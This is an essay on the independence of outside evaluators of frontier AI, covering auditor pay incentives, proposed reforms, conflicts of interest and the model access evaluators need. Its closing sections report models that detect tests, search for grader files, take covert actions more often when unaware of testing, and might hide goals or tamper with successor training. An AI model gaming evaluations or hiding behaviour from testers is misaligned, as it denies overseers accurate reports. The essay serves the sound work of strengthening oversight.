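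In a more extreme case, Boeing employed some of the people who inspected its 737 MAX airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of certifying new designs on its behalf. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to bad sensor data. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that letting Boeing employees act for the FAA had created conflicts of interest and that the FAA's oversight had been inadequate.

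The FAA delegates because manufacturers have technical knowledge that it lacks, and AI developers have a similar advantage over governments. Boeing also withheld important information about the software from the FAA. An independent inspector given the same incomplete information might also have approved the aircraft, so independence alone might not have prevented the crashes.

### What an adverse report could cost

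An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be without anyone making a threat. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year and has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year. Ignoring interest and inflation, the evaluator's expected future fees, in millions of dollars, are:

2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18

Now suppose that an adverse report cuts the yearly chance of renewal to 50%. The expected future fees become:

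2 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

The report costs the evaluator $16 million, or eight years' fees, assuming the developer permanently holds it against the evaluator. If the chance of renewal instead returns to 90% after one year, the evaluator can expect 0.5 × ($2 million + $18 million) = $10 million, and the report still costs it $8 million.

An evaluator that the developer picks and pays can protect its income without lying. It can describe a failure as "limited", accept the developer's explanation for a strange result, or postpone an awkward test until next year. Each decision may be defensible, so this kind of bias is much harder to detect than an invented pollution reading.

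METR takes no fee from the developers whose models it tests, but it could still lose research, influence and perhaps donations if a developer doesn't invite it to test the next model. Refusing the developer's money is a real safeguard, but the developer still chooses the evaluator.

### Alternatives

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It also recommends standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Several larger changes are possible, and most of them work better in combination.

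#### A pooled fund or levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that each contribution would be $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and donors could also contribute.

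In the invented example, this would remove the incentive entirely if the fund chose the evaluator and renewed contracts whether or not the findings were favourable. If the fund paid the $2 million but the developer still decided whom to invite back, an adverse report would cost the evaluator the same $16 million.

A voluntary fund would also depend on the companies being inspected. The authors suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum could convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. One company might threaten to stop paying, or all of them might quietly prefer a fund that hired undemanding evaluators. A compulsory levy would better protect the fund from this pressure, but it would require a law.

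The proposed amounts may now be too low for the work developers have in mind. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its arrangement with Accenture, four times the largest contribution in the proposal, although embedding evaluators is a bigger job than testing finished models.

#### Assignment by a public body

After the financial crisis, Congress came close to requiring that credit rating agencies be assigned to the complex securities they rate. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study a system in which a utility or self-regulatory body would make the assignments. According to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the SEC had to put that system in place unless it found that an alternative would serve investors and the public better.

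The SEC's staff delivered their study in December 2012. The law firm Orrick summarised the study's three options: assign the agencies, modify an existing SEC programme, or pay agencies in ways that reward accuracy. The staff recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held one in May 2013, but a decade later it had still not set up an assignment system.

Politics probably explains part of that, but the staff had also raised a good objection. An issuer could accept the assigned agency's rating and then pay for more ratings from agencies it preferred. A frontier developer could likewise accept a government-assigned evaluator, also hire a friendlier one, and quote the second in its launch announcement. The assigned evaluator's report would still be useful, as long as it was public and readers knew which evaluator the developer had chosen.

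A public body could choose evaluators by expertise, sending biologists to assess biological risks and security researchers to examine safeguards against theft. But it could also favour its political allies, especially while the government is arguing about which evaluators are ideologically acceptable.

#### Random assignment

Gujarat's software uses a lottery because it takes discretion away from everyone. The lottery is also the option with experimental evidence, although it was tested only together with other reforms.

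Assigning evaluators by lottery requires a large enough pool. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same job. AI evaluators specialise, and a lottery to test a model's biological abilities might have only one or two competent entrants. An evaluator who is almost certain to win the next lottery has little reason to please the developer, but can also do poor work with little risk of losing future assignments.

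A more practical version would randomise the checking. The developer or a public body could appoint the main evaluator, and a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of its tests without warning. This would need far fewer qualified evaluators than a full lottery.

#### Rotation

Mandatory rotation limits how much future income an inspector can lose. In the invented example, a three-year limit leaves at most two renewals. An evaluator in its first year could expect 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = $3.42 million in future fees after a favourable report, and 2 × (0.5 + 0.25) = $1.5 million after an adverse one. The expected loss from an adverse report therefore falls from $16 million to $1.92 million, and to zero in the third year, when no renewals remain.

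Some evidence suggests that long relationships inflate ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings but did not default less often. Investors also demanded a discount on these companies' bonds, which suggests that they had noticed the inflated ratings.

But Gujarat's old system already limited an auditor to three years at a factory, and its auditors still falsified more than a quarter of their readings. An auditor could earn a reputation for leniency at one factory and use it to win work at the next. AI evaluators would have the same incentive, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and an evaluator leaving one would want work from the others. Rotation would do more good if someone other than the developers assigned the evaluators.

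Rotation also wastes what an auditor has learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn about the client. That surely applies to an evaluator who must understand a developer's training methods and internal monitoring. A fixed term of several years, which the developer could neither end early nor renew, would let the evaluator learn about the company without having to please it. After Enron, three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to require financial auditors to rotate, but Congress left rotation out of its reforms.

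#### Insurers

An insurer that must pay for accidents has its own reason to want honest inspections. Koivula and Tlaie point to the origins of TÜV, the German inspection organisations that now test cars and medical devices. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

The paper suggests that AI insurers could charge less to developers who undergo credible evaluations. An insurer could go further and appoint the evaluator itself, so a developer that wanted cover would have to give access to an evaluator it did not choose. This is attractive because the insurer would lose money if the evaluator missed something.

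Inspection by insurers works only for losses that the insurer expects to pay. Boilers explode one at a time, and insurers can learn from each explosion. A serious AI failure might harm people in many countries at once and exceed any insurer's ability to pay. Developers have little reason to insure against such harm if the law does not make them liable for it, and insurers can exclude the risks they find hardest to price. Insurers therefore seem best placed to police ordinary failures, such as a customer's data leaking or an agent damaging a company's files.

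Insurers would have their own biases. They compete for customers, so one might appoint a quick and undemanding evaluator to win a developer's business. Research summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) suggests that when investors pay for credit ratings, their preferences are likely to bias the ratings, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors can counteract this. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that removing the issuer's incentive for inflated ratings would not by itself make ratings more accurate.

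### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Gujarat reforms depended on a clear limit to measure against. The legal limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent engineers using the same equipment should get similar readings. That made it possible to catch false reports and to calculate a bonus for accuracy.

AI has no equivalent limit for most dangerous behaviour, and two honest evaluators can reach very different results because one used better prompts or tools. Paying an evaluator to match a second opinion could reward it for copying the usual methods, when an evaluator that finds something everyone else missed may be more valuable.

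Backchecks could still catch some problems. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of tests on the same saved checkpoint, or read the records of individual runs to see whether the first evaluator described them fairly. In one way this is easier than rechecking a pollution reading, since a saved model does not change between visits. But a backcheck of this kind would only show whether the evaluator reported its tests accurately, not whether the tests were strong enough.

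The shortage of qualified evaluators is a harder constraint, at least for now. If regulators barred everyone with a commercial or personal tie to a developer, the remaining evaluators might not be able to do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that several organisations could share an audit when none has all the necessary expertise, but this would not increase the number of experts.

The need for secrecy makes every alternative harder to adopt. A new AI evaluator may learn how a developer trains its models or where its defences are weak, whereas a new pollution auditor learns little that a competitor could use. Rotation and backchecks both give more people this knowledge. An unwilling developer can also use secrecy as an excuse to share as little as possible with an assigned evaluator. The research on credit ratings suggests that this loss of information could matter, since agencies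 may have learned more from the companies that paid them.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator could penalize factories. About one in ten had lost its electricity or another utility at least once in the year before the experiment, and the factories facing the harshest penalties were the ones that cut their pollution. The White House Accord sets no penalty for a developer whose evaluator reports a serious problem. Better incentives for evaluators might still produce more honest reports, but developers would have less reason than the factories did to act on them.

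## How independent are today's evaluators?

An evaluator that refuses a developer's fees may still have other reasons to go easy on it. The evaluator's donors may own shares in the company, its staff may have worked there or want to, and a senior researcher may be married to someone there. The evaluator may also do other business with the company. Nearly every evaluator also needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

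*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. On that definition, a tie to either one does not by itself disqualify an evaluator. How much the tie matters depends on how strong it is, which way it might sway the evaluator and whether readers know about it.

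### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators have responded to these worries with AEF-1, a standard for independent third-party evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a first version of the standard, updated on December 4, 2025. The standard's first-named author, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce and chairs the forum. His co-authors include Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio.

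AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. Its main conditions are:

- The evaluator can at least send the model open-ended queries, and ideally can examine its internals.
- It has enough time, and enough computing power to explore and to repeat its tests.
- It decides the scope of the evaluation, the methods and how to present the results.
- The developer does not "exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
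- The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation.

A checklist at the end turns these conditions into specific questions, including some about shareholdings and current employment.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 allows ordinary fees. It also asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can expect to keep after an unflattering report.

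The letter links to three early adopters: Transluce, for an evaluation of how models handle mental health; METR, for its Frontier Risk Report; and SecureBio, for its working principles. Employees of all three helped write the standard. Young professions often write their own rules, so this is not suspicious, but it makes the early adoptions weak evidence that AEF-1 would satisfy an outsider.

AEF-1 did not satisfy Joe Bak-Coleman, an outside researcher. His November 28, 2026 post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argued that the forum's members were deeply entangled with the industry they wanted to oversee. People involved in the project replied by pointing him to AEF-1. After reading it, he published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which compares the standard with the conflict-of-interest rules of scientific and medical journals, on December 3.

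Some of his complaints are minor. He objects that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors needs about one, and that roughly a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work. A more serious complaint is that AEF-1 seems to ignore decades of research on conflicts of interest in medicine, and so leaves gaps that other fields closed long ago.

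Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps in the AEF-1 checklist with an invented family. A brother and sister start an AI company, and their father invests in it. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, plus new shares. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

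AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts should cover a job offer from the company under test, since any honest reading of "potential conflicts of interest" includes one. But people are good at persuading themselves that their own conflicts are not relevant. Specific questions make that harder, and a false answer to a direct question is harder to excuse than silence. So the criticism of the checklist is fair, but it doesn't show that AEF-1 permits evaluators to hide such ties.

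### Fees, shares and donors

METR takes no money from AI companies and turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute.

METR uses its free access to developers' models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. By that measure, METR controls its payroll but only partly controls its free model access.

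Other evaluators see nothing wrong with fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they would in more established industries. Vals AI charges developers for tests, and its chief executive signed the forum's letter. There is also a practical case for charging fees. Koivula and Tlaie, who want a pooled fund, described philanthropic support in 2025 as unpredictable and insufficient. METR has since raised a lot of money, but an evaluator with less generous donors may have to charge fees or close.

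Donors can also have financial interests in AI companies. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, and the charities then fund evaluators. Part of METR's funding fits this pattern. According to Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first large funding round, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round and former Google head Eric Schmidt also invested. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR money, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Those investments do not show what either man owns today, or that either has ever tried to influence METR.

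Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity built on oil money funded the inspectors. Most would be suspicious, and he is right that passing the money through a nonprofit does not remove the connection. But the comparison is a little unfair, because someone who wanted to protect an investment in Anthropic could find better uses for the money than paying skilled people to look for faults in its models. Many of these donors also say they fear an AI catastrophe, and a donor with that fear could want a harsh report even if it lowered the value of their shares.

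He expects the reply that some investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and says his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, as he quotes it, similarly requires staff to write down the details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. He objects that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This would be easy to fix. METR already names many of its donors, and it could ask the largest ones whether they hold shares in a company it assesses, then publish the answers.

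Shared donors can also give evaluators a reason to exaggerate risks. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the same sources often fund evaluators and the policy groups that want governments to use evaluations. The policy groups are in effect campaigning for the evaluators' income, and the evaluators gain when people believe that models are dangerous. Leicht adds that developers can gain from this belief too, because a frightening result suggests a powerful product. An evaluator's ties to a developer can therefore lead it to exaggerate risks as well as understate them.

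#### The FrontierMath dispute

An earlier dispute concerned a benchmark whose funding was disclosed late. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. That December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored more than 25%, far above any earlier model. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known who was paying.

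In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to do so. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and could not see a separate set of them.

Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated, and its funding did not stop Epoch from publishing an unflattering score. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of about 10%, although it used a different setup and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced. The damage to trust in the benchmark came from keeping the funding secret, and a sentence of disclosure in November would have prevented most of it.

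### Staff who move between developers and evaluators

Page Hedley runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. He has advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and led the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which manages one of the pooled funds that support METR. Bak-Coleman says such careers are common among the forum's members, and that many of their staff came from AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism, or other groups those charities fund.

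The AEF-1 question on employment covers only whether anyone on the evaluation team is "simultaneously" working for the developer or one of its direct competitors. Evaluators can answer no even if they left the developer last month, recently finished a consulting job there, or have a job offer from it.

Academic journals look further back. PNAS, a leading American science journal, treats a competing interest as relevant if it occurred in the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman gives three cases that a rule of this kind, or a question about pending offers, would have covered:

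| Evaluator | Tie | Later or current work |
|---|---|---|
| Luke Hewitt | Consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and appears as a contributor on the GPT-4o system card | Co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o |
| Tom Cunningham | Left OpenAI to join METR | Worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI |
| An unnamed METR evaluator | Was in talks with Anthropic about a job | Worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026 |

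Hewitt came closest to reviewing his own work, since he had contributed to OpenAI's account of the same model. But he had consulted on persuasion rather than mental health, so he was not evaluating his own results.

Cunningham's case is more ordinary, since many inspectors have worked in the industry they inspect. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues, or may have left because he disagreed with them. Readers most need to know whether Cunningham still owns shares, and asking about current employment would not reveal that.

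The job talks are the most worrying of the three, because an evaluator hoping for a job offer from a company has more to gain from pleasing it than one who has left. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosures section of METR's own assessment, so METR appears to have told readers about them while truthfully answering no to the AEF-1 question on employment. This is good evidence that the question is too narrow, but it isn't evidence that METR hid anything.

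Disclosure does not remove the temptation, but medicine has a practical step between disclosure and exclusion. On panels that write treatment guidelines for the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, a member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic could help run tests and explain technical points, while colleagues without such ties wrote the conclusions. This would have been easy for METR if it had enough other people who understood the evidence.

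That proviso is the main reply to complaints about the revolving door. Few people know how companies train frontier models, and most of them learned it by working at those companies. Financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. Banning anyone who had worked at a frontier developer in the past four years would exclude many of the people best able to notice when a company's explanation makes no sense.

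The scarcity of experts is a good argument against banning people with ties to AI developers from evaluation work. But an evaluator can disclose those ties without losing any expertise, by publishing a list of who worked where and when, and who still holds shares.

Good salaries also help. METR's *Careers* page advertises base pay competitive with top AI labs, so its researchers need not leave to earn a decent living. But a developer can also offer shares, which a nonprofit cannot. Anthropic was preparing to go public while METR was assessing it, which can make a job with shares especially attractive.

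### Family, friends and colleagues

Personal ties are harder to write rules for. In the case of the Hugging Face investigator married to Paul Christiano, METR replied that Christiano joined OpenAI's board later, but did not say whether he and OpenAI were already discussing the position. Bak-Coleman found the same gap in the question about employment.

Bak-Coleman also says that AEF-1 has "a soft spot for family, friends, and colleagues", meaning ties like the sister's shares and the father's charity in his invented example. A sibling with a fortune in company shares could influence an evaluator as much as a spouse could, and a question about close relatives would be easy to add.

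The field is so small that a complete list of an evaluator's friends and former colleagues at AI companies would be long, intrusive and not very informative. A sensible disclosure rule might cover people who share a home or finances with the evaluator, close relatives with a large stake in an AI company, and anyone who has recently been the evaluator's manager or business partner.

Ties among evaluators get less attention, but they weaken one of the better remedies, which is to have several organisations examine the same model. Rajiv Dattani is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-founded AIUC, which offers technical tests of AI agents. If METR, Transluce and AIUC all approved the same safeguards, a sceptical reader could reasonably doubt that their opinions were fully independent.

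A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance is

0.2² + *ρ* × 0.2 × 0.8

which comes to 12% when *ρ* is 0.5. The second evaluator still helps, but the chance of a miss is three times as high as it would be with unconnected errors. Nobody has measured this correlation for real evaluators. It probably comes less from friendship than from shared training, tools and assumptions about which risks are worth testing, so a developer that embedded METR alongside a team from a very different background would gain more from the second opinion.

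### Other business with developers and their rivals

Accenture supplies Anthropic's embedded evaluators and also has a large commercial relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal, the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to Accenture's clients, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. Accenture seems unlikely to meet the forum's condition on other business with developers.

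Goodfire's position is more unusual because its known tie is to a competitor of the company it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors.

Bak-Coleman uses the case to show a gap in AEF-1. The clause on control covers only the company whose system is under evaluation. It would not bar an evaluator controlled by OpenAI from assessing Anthropic, or the reverse. The heart association's rules are stricter because they treat a tie to a company as relevant if that company makes a product that competes with one under discussion.

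The announcements show that Anthropic invested in Goodfire and that Goodfire will assess OpenAI, but they don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

The forum's later letter partly closes this gap. Its condition on ownership and governance covers every frontier developer, not just the company under evaluation, so an evaluator controlled by Anthropic would fail it even when evaluating OpenAI. It is less clear whether a minority shareholding counts as ownership. The forum should specify this, because start-ups that study AI models will often have investors from the AI industry.

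Anthropic's stake in Goodfire also affects how readers should interpret Goodfire's findings about OpenAI. Anthropic might benefit if Goodfire found serious faults at OpenAI, so a favourable report from Goodfire would be more convincing than one from an evaluator friendly to OpenAI, and a damaging report would be slightly less convincing. The greater danger may be a leak of confidential information, because an embedded assessor can learn things about OpenAI's models that Anthropic would like to know. OpenAI chose Goodfire after Anthropic's investment was public, which suggests that OpenAI thought it could manage that risk.

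People with a business interest in evaluations can also help write the rules. Leicht recalls that Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while he was involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost political support because of it. He would prefer evaluation companies to be ordinary businesses with no policy mission, working for government institutes or civil society groups that have no stake in selling tests. That would separate the people who say evaluations are necessary from the people who profit from them, but it would also make the evaluators more dependent on fees.

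### The next invitation

An evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to be tactful, even if it takes no fees from AI companies and has no donors with conflicts of interest and no friends in the industry. Adan and colleagues call this pressure on researchers who rely on industry infrastructure "structural capture".

They suggest four questions for judging an evaluator's independence: whether it can choose what to evaluate without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep its programme going from one model release to the next, and try to make a system fail without risking its access. For unreleased models, METR would have to answer no to the first two. It needs the developer's agreement to start, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information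 for the November assessment. METR's answers to the other two depend on the developer's continued goodwill.

Adan and colleagues tested their framework on twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed an evaluation but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and most of these teams were far poorer than METR, so the result doesn't apply directly to METR. But it supports the idea that an organisation can design its own tests and still depend on whoever controls the infrastructure.

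METR does a lot of repeat work with Anthropic that it could lose. METR's *Featured Research* lists at least five pieces of work in partnership with Anthropic between October 2025 and September 2026, including reviews of the company's risk reports and an attempt to defeat its internal monitoring of AI agents.

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this kind of leverage, and the standard's design supports this argument. AEF-1 sets conditions for a single evaluation, but the pressure comes from the prospect of future ones. An evaluator could meet every condition and still soften a sentence in its report to improve its chances of being chosen again.

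A contract can remove some of the pressure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the developer and evaluator agree on rights to systems, information and staff before a review begins, so that the developer cannot restrict access when the evaluator follows up on something alarming. It also warns that giving the developer too much control over the evaluator's notes and records could undermine the assessment. These terms protect the current review, but to protect later ones, the contract would have to cover several model releases and let the developer end it only for stated reasons, such as a security breach. The forum's call for protection from retaliation has a similar aim, but its letter does not specify whether declining to renew an invitation would count as retaliation.

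### Whether ties have changed any findings

METR's work on Anthropic is the best place to look for whether ties to a developer affect an evaluator's findings, because the ties are well documented and the results are partly public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the company's use of a staff survey, including the sample size and question wording. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

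An evaluator determined to flatter Anthropic would not have written these reviews. Anthropic kept working with METR after the first one and is discussing a role for it as an embedded evaluator, so METR did not lose its access by being critical. But Anthropic had reasons to tolerate criticism, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was campaigning for outside scrutiny. A developer under less public attention might respond differently.

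Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that METR had "complete independence" to form its own conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He is not a neutral source, and he could not know whether anyone at METR had privately softened their wording. METR's disagreements with Anthropic are better evidence of its independence than his statement.

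The critics have shown that ties exist. Evaluators have moved from developers to organisations that assess them, one discussed a job with the company under assessment, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses Anthropic's main rival. Neither Bak-Coleman's examples of staff moves nor the Goodfire investment shows that anyone changed a score or conclusion because of such a tie. His argument is mainly about whether the public should trust the arrangement, which does not require proof that a report was corrupted.

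The lack of a proven case of bias is only mildly reassuring, because a biased finding would be hard to detect. Researchers in Gujarat caught dishonest pollution auditors by sending other engineers to take the same measurements. To do the same here, a second team without ties to Anthropic would need to see the evidence METR saw and reach its own conclusions. The public version of the November assessment doesn't allow this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

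## How much access does a sound evaluation need?

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still reach the wrong conclusion if it sees too little. How much it needs to see depends on the claim. Anyone with an account can show that a model writes working malware, because one success is enough. Showing that a model has never deceived its developer would take evidence from inside the company.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. More of one doesn't make up for too little of another. An evaluator with the full training data may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) if it cannot look inside the model.

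### What each kind of access adds

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can find out whether a particular prompt gets a dangerous response. This black-box testing finds real dangers and exposes few of the developer's secrets, but evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts. Mallen told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions about settings outside the test. Agents take more work to evaluate because they can reach the right result through a forbidden shortcut. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine everything the agent did along the way, as they explain in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*.

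If a model doesn't explain how to grow a pathogen, its outputs may not show whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing. To find out, evaluators need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and a way to switch off the separate filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. The difference matters because an attacker who gets past the safeguards can use whatever knowledge the model has.

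The raw chain of thought can help show whether a model failed a test by mistake or on purpose. A written plan to get some questions wrong is strong evidence that it failed on purpose. Finding no such plan is much weaker evidence of a mistake, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

Charnock and colleagues use the term "grey-box" for access that falls between black-box and white-box. It includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a specific dangerous answer, an evaluator who collects 10,000 responses has only a 63% chance of seeing it, while one with log-probabilities can calculate its likelihood directly. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. Without fine-tuning, outside evaluators can't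 tell whether a little retraining would bring back a dangerous skill that safety training had suppressed.

White-box access includes activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Evaluators need these to investigate whether a model recognised a test without saying so. They may also find that safety training taught the model to hide an unwanted goal but did not remove it.

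Evaluators can use earlier checkpoints to see whether bad behaviour appeared during training and then stopped being visible. To find out why it appeared, they need the training data and logs. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives the example of a model that fakes good behaviour in an artificial test. This would be much more worrying if the model had also been rewarded for faking good behaviour in its real training, and only the training records could show whether it had.

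Apollo also wants a log of how the developer responded to problems during training. Suppose engineers see alarming reasoning in a half-trained model and add examples of more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once might be sensible, but doing it repeatedly may teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning while its behaviour stays the same. An evaluator who saw only the final data could miss this.

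Staff interviews can show which warnings employees noticed but never wrote down, and why they went ahead anyway. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents uses interviews, transcripts and a study of the training conditions, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. People forget things and protect their colleagues, so interviews are most useful when they lead to a document or log that an evaluator can check.

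Finally, only records of internal deployment can show what a model did in the company's own work, where it had real permissions and took tasks from real employees, because tests can't reconstruct this afterwards.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which can lead it to behave differently during the test. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, described models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests and reasoned about what the grader wanted (*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, talk summary, November 2025).

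Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI which found that a model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. Researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages into other runs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model still took no covert action in most runs, but a tester who saw only ordinary outputs would have underestimated the problem. That tester also could not have done the experiment, because ordinary access does not include editing a model's reasoning.

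In May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo Research had observed, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*. But counting how often a model mentions being tested is becoming a less reliable way to measure that awareness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, according to the trade site Forkast. Apollo warned that the lower rate could mean either that the newer model is less aware of tests or that its awareness is harder to see.

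Because Anthropic had Mythos Preview's activations, it could examine more closely whether the model was aware of being tested. The model mentioned a test in 0.8% of cases, but in 6.5%, tools that read its activations found signs of awareness it had not mentioned. These tools can be wrong, since they may respond to something that often accompanies a test rather than to awareness of it. Even so, an outsider with only the written reasoning would have had no reason to suspect the higher figure.

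Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. The figures don't quite support "always", but a tester who cannot measure awareness has no good reason to assume it is harmless.

Apollo asks developers to give outside evaluators the same kinds of access that their own testers had, unless they can show that an alternative works as well. That would include any means of suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. When Anthropic dampened the internal signals associated with tests in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. If a developer's staff can suppress this awareness and outsiders can test only the ordinary version, the outsiders' results will be less reliable.

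### Why testing the final checkpoint comes too late

In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It also gave three general reasons for moving beyond such tests.

Harm can occur during internal deployment, for instance if a model runs copies of itself on the company's computers without permission or tampers with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover all its agents. Evaluation results can also be misleading if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

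These problems need different remedies. Testing earlier addresses the timing, but an evaluator still has to inspect the company's controls to judge them, and evaluation awareness can persist however early the tests are run. A developer that offered black-box tests six months earlier would therefore have answered only part of Apollo's argument.

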